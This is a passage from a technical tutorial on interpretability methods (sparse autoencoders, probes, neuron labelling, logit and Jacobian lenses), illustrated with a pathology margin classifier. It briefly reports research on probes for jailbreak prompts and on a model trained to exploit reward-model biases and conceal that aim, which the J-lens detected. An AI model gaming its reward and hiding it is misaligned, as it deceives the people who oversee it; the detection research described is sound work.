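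This preference for fewer features can combine concepts that the model handles separately. Suppose (1, 0) stands for "tumour margin" and (0, 1) for "negative". If the two often occur together, training may produce a single feature for both. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) describes this problem and two others. One concept can split into several narrower features, and a general feature can score zero on texts where it should be active because a narrower feature has absorbed it.

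### Measuring the fit

The first measure is the share of the activations' variance that the autoencoder reproduces:

variance explained = 1 − Var(x − x̂) / Var(x)

Var is the sum of the variances of the numbers in the vector. If the activations have a total variance of 50 and the errors have a total variance of 14, the autoencoder explains 72% of the variance.

The missing 28% may or may not matter to the model. To find out, researchers put x̂ in place of x, let the model finish its computation, and see how much worse its predictions get:

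loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_original) / (L_zero − L_original)

Each L is the model's average prediction loss with the original activation, the autoencoder's version of it, or the activation set to zero. If these losses are 2.0, 2.2 and 6.0, the loss recovered is 1 − (2.2 − 2.0)/(6.0 − 2.0), or 95%.

That score sounds better than it is, because zeroing a whole layer's activation usually ruins the model's predictions. If zeroing had raised the loss to 10.0, the same autoencoder would have scored 97.5%. O'Neill and colleagues cite a case in which inserting an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4 reduced its performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The raw increase in loss is worth reporting too. For a classifier, one can count how many predictions change.

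Good scores on both measures don't mean that the features are the right ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data built from known features. Three of the four autoencoder designs found only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. True features may be easier or harder to find in real activations, but nobody has a list of them to check against.

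The features also depend on the autoencoder's random starting values. O'Neill and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn substantially different features when those values differ. Someone who trains only one autoencoder can't tell which of its features would appear again. A sensible precaution is to train two or three, match their features by direction, and rely mainly on those that appear every time. Even these need testing, since separate runs can share the bias towards combined features.

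### Reusing an existing dictionary

Users of popular models can often download a ready-made dictionary. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope covers the Gemma 2 models, and similar collections exist for Llama and Qwen. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that each Gemma Scope dictionary needed 4 to 16 billion tokens of training text, and that the whole collection took over 20% as much computing as training GPT-3. The collections mostly cover text-generating models, so a team with a BERT-type margin classifier would probably have to train its own dictionary.

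A dictionary trained on general text may lack features for a specialist domain. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B on educational web pages. It explained 72% of the variance on similar pages, 57% on chemistry texts and 46% on Russian.

Their remedy is to keep the general dictionary and train a small second autoencoder on the dictionary's errors, x − x̂, using domain text. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs. The second autoencoder had 1,024 features, about five of which were active for each token. The table shows the variance explained after adapting the dictionary to United Nations debates.

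| Dictionary | General web text | UN debates |
|---|---|---|
| General dictionary, unchanged | 0.719 | 0.695 |
| With a second autoencoder trained on its errors | 0.719 | 0.774 |
| With 1,024 new features in the same dictionary | 0.716 | 0.774 |
| With all features trained further on UN debates | 0.515 | 0.850 |

The second autoencoder preserved the fit on general text, as intended. But adding 1,024 randomly initialized features to the existing dictionary and training only those did almost as well. Which method is used matters much less than keeping the old features fixed.

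A dictionary may also fit poorly if the model has changed since the dictionary was trained. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) applied a dictionary for the base version of Gemma 2 2B to the chat version. Replacing activations with their reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.886 in the chat model and 0.863 in the base model, so the dictionary fitted both about equally well. However, both increases are large, and the test used general web text instead of conversations.

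Dictionaries trained on web text can also miss what chat training added. O'Neill and colleagues cite a study in which dictionaries trained on chat data had features for refusing a request, but dictionaries trained on pre-training text did not. So a base model's dictionary can fit a fine-tuned model well overall and still lack the feature that fine-tuning created, which is probably the one the user wants to find.

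How well a released dictionary fits a modified model also depends on how the weights were changed. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied released dictionaries to pruned models, in which some of the weights are set to zero. For Gemma 3 1B, the unexplained variance was 1.1% before pruning. With half the weights pruned, it was 2.4% with the Wanda pruning method and 7.7% with magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights. Fine-tuning changes weights differently, so these figures don't apply to fine-tuned models, but they are a good reason to measure the fit on each new model.

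It helps to measure the effects of the text and the model separately. If the base model's dictionary fits the base model worse on pathology reports than on web pages, the text is causing the poor fit. If it fits the reports well in the base model but badly in the fine-tuned one, fine-tuning has changed the activations, and training the dictionary further on the new ones is worth trying. Comparing the two models feature by feature usually requires a crosscoder, which a later section covers.

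### Training a dictionary on medical text

O'Neill and colleagues argue that too many of the features in general dictionaries represent common patterns. They trained new dictionaries on layer 20 activations from two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers (roughly 50 million tokens). The dictionaries had between about 16,000 and a million features.

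On medical text, variance explained was about 15–20% higher than for Gemma Scope dictionaries, whatever the number of active features. This could mean percentage points or a relative increase, so a baseline of 70%, for example, would rise to either 85–90% or about 80–84%. Loss recovered was also higher. A linear map from the original activations to each autoencoder's errors was more accurate for Gemma Scope, which suggests that its dictionaries had missed features they could have represented.

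The comparison favours the new dictionaries because it uses the kind of text they were trained on. O'Neill and colleagues don't describe holding out any text for testing, and training used 49 million of the roughly 50 million tokens. When Koriagin and colleagues trained every feature further on the UN debates, variance explained rose by 15.5 percentage points on the debates and fell by 20.4 points on general text. The gain on medical text is therefore about what one would expect from training a dictionary on its test domain.

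This is still a real advantage for someone who will only use the dictionary on that domain, and the medical dictionaries needed at most about 1% as many training tokens as Gemma Scope's. But the training text has to resemble the text the dictionary will be used on. About 94% of the medical examples came from a single collection of questions for medical entrance exams, which don't look much like pathology reports. A hospital would need to test the dictionary on its own reports before relying on it.

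The features that O'Neill and colleagues list from their medical dictionaries look more useful than the general ones from Gemma Scope. The medical dictionaries had features for infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur, and statements that something had no effect. The Gemma Scope examples included features for the words "often" and "get" and the articles "a" and "an". The general features had equally clear labels. The description of the "get" feature predicted almost perfectly where the feature would be active (an F1 of 0.99). A clear label is therefore weak evidence that a feature is relevant to the task.

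The medical list also included a non-clinical feature, which was active on the "lapse" in "prolapse" whether the text was about a heart valve or a uterus.

A small hospital may not have enough text to train a dictionary from scratch. The San Francisco pathology reports contain only about 1.4 million tokens. O'Neill and colleagues had over thirty times as much text, and Koriagin and colleagues used a billion tokens for each domain. With so little data, many features in a dictionary of 16,000 would probably represent phrases from individual reports. A much smaller dictionary or one of the statistical methods described below would be a better start.

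### Explaining medical search results

An autoencoder can also work on embeddings of whole texts. In a medical search engine, a model called an embedder turns each query and each passage into a single vector. The engine ranks passages by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained top-k autoencoders on the output of three embedders without changing the embedders. One embedder, from Google's Gemini family, provides only final embeddings, so the method works even without access to a model's weights.

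They ranked passages by comparing the feature scores instead of the original vectors. Since a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good search results, they added a relevance loss, InfoNCE. For one query it is

−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ) ) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the query and a relevant passage, each s⁻ is the query's similarity to another passage in the batch, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences between these similarities. With τ = 0.1 and one other passage, s⁺ = 0.8 and s⁻ = 0.6 give a loss of 0.13. If training lowers s⁻ to 0.4, the loss falls to 0.02.

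The training collection, CURE, has 244,600 passages and 2,000 clinical questions; 1,400 of the questions are for training and 400 are for testing. The other five collections were not used for training. The table gives results for BGE, a general-purpose embedder. Scores range from 0 to 100 and are higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten results.

| Collection | Original BGE | 64 active features | 256 active features | Same training, not sparse |
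|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | 53.1 | 57.1 | 60.5 | 61.9 |
| NFCorpus | 38.2 | 31.9 | 35.6 | 36.6 |
| MIRIAD | 77.2 | 68.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Bioinformatics | 27.0 | 22.5 | 28.1 | 27.2 |
| Biology | 12.7 | 8.3 | 10.1 | 8.4 |
| Medical Sciences | 27.8 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 27.3 |

The gain on CURE comes from training on its labelled questions, since the non-sparse version gained even more. The original embeddings were usually better on the unseen collections. With 256 active features, the sparse versions fell below the originals on 12 of the 15 scores across the three embedders. They did hold up better than the non-sparse version on some of the collections least like CURE.

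In return for the lower scores, users can see where a ranking comes from. Each passage's similarity to the query is now a sum with one term per feature, the query's score multiplied by the passage's. Bouchacourt and Brison use this to examine a failed search, which asked what laboratory monitoring newborns on oral retinoids need and how often. The passage with the answer ranked 23rd. A passage about acne patients, which never mentioned children, ranked fourth. These are the scores for the acne passage on the four features that most separated the two:

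| Feature | Query | Acne passage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinoids | 0.400 | 0.375 | 0.150 |
| Laboratory | 0.183 | 0.306 | 0.056 |
| Surveillance | 0.220 | 0.229 | 0.050 |
| Infant health | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.256, about 53% of the acne passage's total similarity. The correct passage recommended liver function tests every three months but didn't contain the words "laboratory" or "monitoring", and its scores for laboratory and surveillance were zero. It scored higher only on infant health, which wasn't enough to outrank the acne passage. A developer could give more weight to features that describe the patient group, then check whether other searches get worse.

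This account is faithful to how the sparse system ranked the two passages, at least for the part of the similarity that the four features cover, which is only 35% for the correct passage. It may not be faithful to BGE, because the relevance loss was meant to change the ranking. A hospital that searched with BGE and used the autoencoder only for explanations could explain a ranking that its users never saw. The example also comes from the version with 64 active features, which scored lowest on all five unseen collections.

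Bouchacourt and Brison also asked five medical experts to read a feature's description and predict whether the feature would be active on a passage. The experts' averaged answers were right in 27 of 30 cases. But the features came from the 60 with the best automatic scores, so a typical feature is probably harder to interpret.

### Clusters and independent components

An older approach sorts activations into clusters. *NxPlain* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2023) is a web tool that does this for a model and texts that the user uploads. It records a vector for each word in context and repeatedly merges the most similar vectors and clusters, so that words the model represents similarly end up together. It then checks whether most words in a cluster share a known category, such as "comparative adjective" or "month of the year". Many clusters match no known category, and the user has to read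 their words to interpret them.

NxPlain explains a prediction by scoring the input words with integrated gradients and displaying the clusters that contain the highest-scoring ones. In one film review the top word was "captures", which belonged to a cluster of positive verbs. The clusters could also alert a developer to bias, for example if a model groups "immigrant" with hostile terms such as "alien" rather than with "resident". A cluster of numbered headings among the margin classifier's influential words would be a good reason to test the template.

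Dalvi and colleagues' evidence does not establish their conclusion that the model used the concept of positive verbs to classify the film review. Integrated gradients indicate that "captures" mattered, and clustering indicates that its vector resembles those of other positive verbs, but the model may have responded to something else about the word. The method also assigns each occurrence of a word to only one cluster, whereas an autoencoder can give it several features. Dalvi and colleagues present the tool as a demonstration and don't measure how often its explanations are right.

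Independent component analysis, another old method, looks for directions with an unusual distribution of scores. Along a random direction, activations tend to follow a bell curve. A direction that corresponds to a concept should be near zero for most tokens and far from zero for a few, which gives a sharper peak and longer tails. Liu and Han's version works as follows:

1. Record about a million activations at one layer and scale each to the same length, so that a few very large ones don't dominate.
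2. Subtract the average, then transform the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated.
3. Rotate the axes until the scores along them are as far from a bell curve as possible.

They applied this to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. To test whether people could interpret the components, they drew 50 at random from each model. For each component, annotators read the highest-scoring texts and wrote new sentences that should or shouldn't activate it. The annotators found a usable label for 142 of the 150 components and were highly confident in 127. A second expert fully supported 121 of those 127 labels and partly supported the other six. Repeating the exercise with random directions would show how often annotators can find a label for those too.

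The components also did about as well as public autoencoders when Liu and Han trained classifiers on only a few features. Removing a small number of components affected the intended class more, and other classes less, than removing the same number of autoencoder features. Autoencoders matched or surpassed the components as more were removed.

The main limitation is that the method can't return more components than an activation has dimensions, so a BERT-sized model gets at most 768. Some layers had even fewer because the rotation didn't converge. A hospital may find this acceptable, since the San Francisco reports contain enough tokens to supply a million activations, and the method takes little enough compute to repeat whenever the model or the reports change. However, Liu and Han fitted their components on general text, so their success rate may not hold for pathology reports, where the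 same phrases recur constantly.

### Whether simple probes do just as well

If dictionaries capture a model's concepts, a classifier built from a few features should beat an ordinary probe, especially when labels are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 binary classification datasets, mainly using Gemma 2 9B and Gemma Scope. For each dataset, they selected up to 128 features whose average scores differed most between the two labels and trained a linear classifier on them. They compared it with five standard methods applied to the original activations.

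They tested whether adding the autoencoder would help someone who already had the five methods. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data, once with the autoencoder among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they picked the autoencoder on 14 datasets, but adding it slightly lowered average test performance. Adding it brought no meaningful average gain with few examples or unbalanced labels. On mislabelled data, it didn't beat an ordinary linear probe in a direct comparison.

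The features also generalized poorly when the text changed. One feature almost perfectly identified English sentences containing "living room". When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, the feature did only a little better than chance, because it wasn't active on the French phrase. A similar failure could occur if a second hospital wrote "resection edge" instead of "margin".

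Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result for harmful requests to a chatbot. They trained probes on one set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, and tested them on others. A linear probe was almost perfect on the new jailbreaks. Probes on sparse autoencoder features did worse, even after the team narrowed the gap by training the autoencoder further on chat data. The team decided to make improving sparse autoencoders a lower research priority.

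Peng and colleagues accept these results but argue that they test autoencoders on the wrong task. In each test, the researcher already knew the concept and had labels for it. A reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation, so there was little reason to expect the autoencoder to do better. It is supposed to have an advantage when nobody knows which concept to look for, as when researchers want to know what makes people click on a headline. In a reply to the DeepMind post, the researcher Sam Marks made the related point that even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that work better on new data. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge this possibility.

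The negative studies offer some evidence for the discovery argument. Smith and colleagues found that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm. They fixed the data, and doubt they would have noticed the flaw with linear probes alone. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human-written and AI-written text, where the AI text more often ended in a full stop. But they could also find this flaw with an ordinary probe, by running the probe over general text and looking at the highest-scoring tokens.

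A probe is the better choice for margin status, which has labels. For unexplained errors, a dictionary is worth trying, but only after simpler checks such as sorting the errors by hospital and report length. The user would compute each feature's average score on negative reports the classifier got wrong and on those it got right, then read the reports behind the largest differences. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, about 160 would pass a significance test at the 1% level by chance, so it is best to search for candidates in half of the reports and check them in the other half. If a feature for numbered headings passes both times, the layout swap described earlier will show whether the headings change the prediction.

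## Naming a neuron or feature and testing the name on other text

Suppose a feature is active on most of the reports that the margin classifier gets wrong, and the twenty passages that activate it most strongly all come from numbered templates written at the referral centre. Both "numbered heading" and "report from the referral centre" fit those passages, but the two names lead to different repairs. Rereading the passages won't show which name is right. A name is a prediction about text that nobody has looked at yet, so it has to be tested on other text.

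This method applies to a single neuron, a feature from a sparse autoencoder, or any other direction that gives each passage a score. Below, "unit" means any of these, and a unit "fires" on a passage when its activation passes a cut-off the user chooses.

### How labelling works

1. Run a large collection of text through the model and record the unit's activation on each passage.
2. Pick some passages where the unit fires strongly, some where it fires weakly and some where it doesn't fire. A name based only on the strongest passages is often too narrow, and the ones without any firing show what the name has to exclude.
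3. Have a person or a language model read them and propose a name.
4. Give the name to a different person or model, along with new passages but no activations, and ask which passages the unit fires on.
5. Compare the answers with the recorded activations.

OpenAI automated both the naming and the testing in 2023. The Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技 reports in *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) that GPT-4 wrote explanations for the neurons of the smaller GPT-2, and the team checked how well these explanations predicted the neurons' activations. Most predicted them poorly. Nick Cammarata recalls in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Results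 like these led many researchers to turn to sparse autoencoders.

Some evaluations compare a proposed name with a "correct" one rather than with the neuron's activations. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) advises against this because many neurons have no single correct description. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which used crowdsourced ratings, warns that raters without domain knowledge may prefer simple descriptions to more complex ones. On pathology reports, such a rater might accept "medical terms" for a unit that fires only on mentions of tumour growing along nerves.

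### A name that fails on legal text

A hypothetical unit fires on 40 of 1,000 medical passages, and someone names it "a test came back negative". A second reader, who can't see the activations, finds 45 passages that fit the name, and the unit fires on 36 of those. The second reader then does the same with 1,000 passages from court judgments, where the passages that fit are about drug tests and paternity tests.

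| Text | Unit fires | Passages that fit the name | Both | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 40 | 45 | 36 | 80% | 90% |
| Legal | 30 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 7% |

Precision is the share of passages fitting the name that make the unit fire (36/45), and recall is the share of the unit's firings that the name covers (36/40).

A broader name, such as "something that someone looked for and didn't find", might explain the drop in recall, since it would include missing evidence for a legal claim. It wouldn't explain the drop in precision, because the unit didn't fire in eight legal passages where a test did come back negative, and the broader name would get those eight wrong too. The precision estimate is uncertain because it rests on only ten passages (the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 56%). Recall is more clearly low, since even the top of its interval is only about 22%.

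The mix of test passages can also make a name look more accurate than it is. In the medical set, the name fitted nine of the 960 passages with no firing. A test on the 40 firing passages and only 40 of the others would include, on average, fewer than one of those nine, and would give a precision of about 99%.

The layout of the test can also distort the result. If the passages on which the neuron or feature fires always come first in the file, a language model acting as judge could do well without using the name. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines structural shortcuts in the data for such tests. Shuffling the passages removes the most obvious shortcut.

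A description may also score well without being specific to its unit. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) tested descriptions of features in robot-control models on video clips. Its measure, AUROC, is the chance that a clip on which the feature is active gets a higher rating than one on which it isn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The descriptions averaged 0.76. One scored 0.97, but descriptions borrowed from other features scored 0.92 on the same clips. Several features concerned moving objects, and any of their descriptions would have scored well. Another description scored 0.42, worse than guessing. With about 24 clips for each description, a single score was uncertain by roughly 0.2 either way, so the paper treats individual descriptions as hypotheses.

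### The interpretability illusion

The legal example is invented, but Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe the same problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They were looking for meaningful neurons, and in a pilot on one dataset, many neurons seemed to have clear meanings. Many of those meanings disappeared on other datasets.

They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT without fine-tuning it. The sentences came from questions on the website Quora, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they stored the classification token's final vector. They use "neuron" to mean one of the 768 numbers in that vector, not one of the feed-forward neurons described in the first section.

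The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In the question-answering passages, the top sentences were about historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of briefcases and pockets. Someone who saw only one of these sets would have named the neuron with confidence.

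To see how common this was, two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was the top ten for some direction or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons and in only 4 of the 29 random draws. But they also found one in 27 of the 33 sets from directions that Bolukbasi and colleagues chose at random. So a clear pattern in the top ten is not evidence that the model uses that direction. The average neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

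These are small samples, and the annotators' habits varied a lot. One found 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three causes for the illusion. The first is over-eager annotators. The second is that each collection occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, so that a linear classifier can tell the collections apart with high accuracy. The top sentences for a direction therefore come from a different region in each collection. The third is that sentences close together within a region tend to be alike, so the ten at the far end of almost any direction will have something in common. Unusual sentences made the problem worse on Quora, where the most distant 1% took up 48% of the top-ten places, but the illusion remained when the researchers left them out.

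They distinguish three ways in which BERT could represent a concept:

- A **local** concept is a cluster. Sentences about mathematics may sit together, but no direction leads to more and more mathematics.
- A **dataset-level** concept has a direction, but the direction works only in the region where one collection lies.
- A **global** concept has a direction that works from any starting point.

To look for directions, they sorted each collection by a neuron's activation, cut it into five equal groups and counted how often a given word appeared in each. A neuron–word pair passed if the count consistently rose or consistently fell from one group to the next. Five groups have 120 possible orders and only two meet this test, so a pair would pass by chance in any one collection 1.7% of the time. Between 23% and 30% of pairs passed in a single collection, but 1.9% passed in all four.

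That last figure is still far above chance, which would be less than one in ten million for four independent collections, so global directions exist. But only about one pair passed in all four collections for every fourteen that passed in a typical single collection. The words that passed in all four most often included *can*, *is* and *are*, which are not the concepts a clinician would be looking for.

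### Why domain data alone can't reveal it

Someone who inspects a model only on pathology reports sees one region of the space. Within that region, a global direction and a dataset-level one look the same, and a tight cluster can look like either. More reports of the same kind don't help tell them apart. A name can predict activations well on unseen reports from the same hospital and still fail on reports from another hospital, much as the "living room" feature in the previous section failed on French.

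A dataset-level name is good enough if the classifier will only ever process reports from one hospital in one template. It becomes unreliable when the template changes or when someone uses it to explain an error on an unusual report. Labels from public dictionaries carry the opposite risk, because they usually describe what a feature does on web text and may not hold on pathology reports.

Single neurons are probably more likely to mislead in a fine-tuned classifier's last layer than in the base model's. In Hsu and colleagues' models, most of the variation in that layer lay along two components that separated the labels. Many random directions through such a layer would put positive margins at one end and negative margins at the other. A user who checked its 768 neurons one at a time could therefore find dozens of apparent positive-margin neurons that all reflect the same pattern.

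### The 2026 case for single neurons

Cammarata started OpenAI's labelling project in 2023 and now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks. In the October essay, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence and that most feed-forward neurons in modern models are understandable as they are. In newer models, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as positive, and Cammarata counts each sign separately, as a "pole". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

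Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on how far one goes into weak activations and on what counts as one thing. One neuron that started out as a detector for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" as well, and eventually to "do it yourself", where the two letters are never adjacent. Cammarata counts this as one function that has branched out, though a stricter reader might count two. Another neuron, for the Titanic, seemed to have unrelated functions, but it was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The labelling tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. The models, tools and criteria all differ from those of 2023, so 1.7% and 90% aren't directly comparable.

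The essay's blind test is more informative than the headline figure. According to DeepTech深科技, AI agents wrote explanations for 200 randomly chosen neurons, then used them to write new passages that should activate each neuron and near misses that shouldn't. Among the explanations that could be assessed, 76% of the new passages activated the neuron strongly, compared with 11% of the near misses. This resembles precision in the worked example. The test doesn't measure recall, because the passages are based on the explanation and don't cover anything else the neuron responds to.

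*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study from November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), tested descriptions on the related model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but random text is an easy contrast. If the errors were 5% each way and a neuron activated on one passage in a hundred, only about 16% of the passages the judge picked would be real activations. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description, which reversed 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron. Agents also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

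Tigges and colleagues also found that most neurons have little effect on a model's predictions on any given token. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts they studied, the prediction loss rose by 2.9%. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already reported in January that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders.

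However, a sparse set of neurons can still be large. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron has a good name, 286,000 names are too many for a person to read to explain one token. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure.

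Also in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published work from a fellowship programme at Anthropic that starts from the other end. They asked what a neuron contributes to the output, as well as what makes it fire. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation:

contribution = activation × w

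The neuron's vector w stays the same in every context, and only the size and sign of its multiplier change. Shone and Dunlap translated these vectors into words with the J-lens, which uses averaged gradients to estimate what a vector inside the model stands for. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were more spread out, and it usually took changes to many neurons to make a model get one wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

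One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes "John" a more likely next word when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. Someone who labelled the neuron on computer-security text and then on religious text would find two seemingly unrelated patterns, and would miss that the neuron promotes the same word in both.

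The 1% figure depends partly on how good the J-lens readings are. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, note that some text positions contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average used to build the lens. Their revised version filters out much of this noise. The figure also concerns concepts added at the same moment, so it isn't an estimate of how many neurons fire on only one kind of text.

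### Do the new results answer the old one?

Shone and Dunlap cite the 2021 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues as one reason researchers moved away from neurons. Shone and Dunlap's results weaken that paper as a reason to ignore feed-forward neurons, but mostly because it studied the coordinates of BERT's final vector instead. It found that random directions gave patterns as often as the coordinates did. There is more reason to treat feed-forward neurons as natural units, because the model applies a non-linear function to each one separately.

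The 2021 warning about names still applies. Neuron 221 might well have passed a test like the one on 200 neurons. An agent told that the neuron detects questions about the meaning of songs would write more such questions, and many would probably score highly, but the agent would never try the sentences that begin with dates. Knowing what a neuron adds to the output, such as "John", also doesn't let a user predict which passages will make it fire.

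Searching billions of tokens is safer than relying on one dataset, but how much it helps depends on what the collection contains. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked which texts Goodfire's results were based on, and suggested trying nonsense, system prompts, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. To address the 2021 result directly, researchers could take names written from one collection, such as Quora, and score them on another, such as novels, for both feed-forward neurons and random directions. If the neurons' names scored much better on the second collection than the random directions' names, the illusion would be a minor worry for those neurons. The test would still need repeating on BERT-type classifiers, since Cammarata's language-model audits and the two November studies used text-generating models.

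### A checking routine

This is too much work for a dictionary of 16,384 features. It makes sense for the handful that someone plans to act on.

1. Choose the kinds of text before reading any passages. For the margin classifier, these could be reports from each hospital, other clinical notes, and something unrelated such as court judgments.
2. From each kind, collect passages at several levels of activation, including some where the unit doesn't fire. Set half of them aside.
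3. Mix in random passages and the top passages from random directions, and don't tell the annotator which are which. If the random directions get equally convincing names, the names aren't evidence about the unit. A copy of the model with random weights is a further control, because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns, even sparse autoencoders can yield plausible explanations for such a network.
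4. Write the name from one kind of text and score it on the unseen passages of every kind. Record precision and recall separately, using a realistic mix of passages. Someone who knows pathology should judge at least a sample.
5. Score the names of other units on the same passages. If they do nearly as well, the name is too general.
6. Write near misses. For a unit named "positive tumour margin", one would be a report in which only the benign margin is positive.
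7. Put the limits into the name. "Negative test result, in pathology reports from the first hospital" is clumsy, but it stops the next user from applying it to the other hospital's reports.
8. Check what the unit adds to the output, then switch it off and see whether the prediction changes. A unit with an accurate name may have no effect on the margin label.
9. After any further fine-tuning, score the old name again before using it.

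## Finding the subject of fine-tuning in activation differences

Subtracting a base model's activations from a fine-tuned model's gives a vector that isn't directly readable. Labeling it from the passages that score highest on it can be misleading, as the previous section showed. Three quicker methods use the model's own vocabulary to interpret a vector. They suit text-generating models and accept either an activation or a difference between two activations.

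### Turning a vector into words

The logit lens skips the rest of the model. It takes an activation h from a middle layer, applies the rescaling that normally comes at the end, and multiplies the result by W_U, the matrix that turns a final vector into one logit per token:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

The logit lens ranks the tokens that the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. As *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* explains, this wrongly assumes that an early layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. Suppose an activation is (2, 1) and, ignoring rescaling, the logit lens uses these numbers as the logits for "cake" and "stocks". It then gives "cake" a probability of 73%. But if the remaining layers swap the two numbers, the model itself will give "stocks" 73%.

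A Patchscope runs the model's remaining layers, which the logit lens skips. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, copy an activation into a run of the model on a different prompt and let the model continue from there. One such prompt is "man → man; 1135 → 1135; hello → hello; ?", where the copied vector replaces the one for the question mark. The prompt repeats each item, so the model should continue with a word for whatever the vector represents. From layer 10 onwards, this method predicted the model's eventual next token better than the logit lens did on four models with 6 to 13 billion weights. However, the layers after the swap can add information. If the copied vector is for France and the model answers "Paris", the vector may have held only the country.

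The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to interpret neurons, replaces the remaining layers with their average effect. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They calculated how a small change to an activation at layer l would change the final vector at the same position and at every later one, then averaged the results over a thousand texts:

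J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), over texts and positions with t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(l) · h))

In the two-number example, J is the matrix that swaps the numbers, so the J-lens correctly gives "stocks". Because later positions count too, the list can include words the model may use later in the text.

On a question that required identifying Mars to reach the answer "red", the J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" at successive depths. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in earlier ones. Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step. The J-lens recovered that step more reliably on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two.

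They also tried the J-lens on a model that earlier researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score answers during training, and to hide this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens at the start of its answers, even to questions like "What is 17 times 23?" The J-lens found neither word in a comparison model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens found neither in the trained model. So fine-tuning can leave a trace even on unrelated prompts.

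The J-lens can name only concepts that fit in one token. "Prompt injection" comes out as two entries, and a pathology term such as "seminal vesicle invasion" would probably come out in pieces, if at all. The list also doesn't show how its words relate. The results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and even in the middle layers some lists make no sense to a reader. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large commercial models and don't know how well the method carries over to small ones, where the failed replication on GPT-2 suggests caution.

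### The Activation Difference Lens

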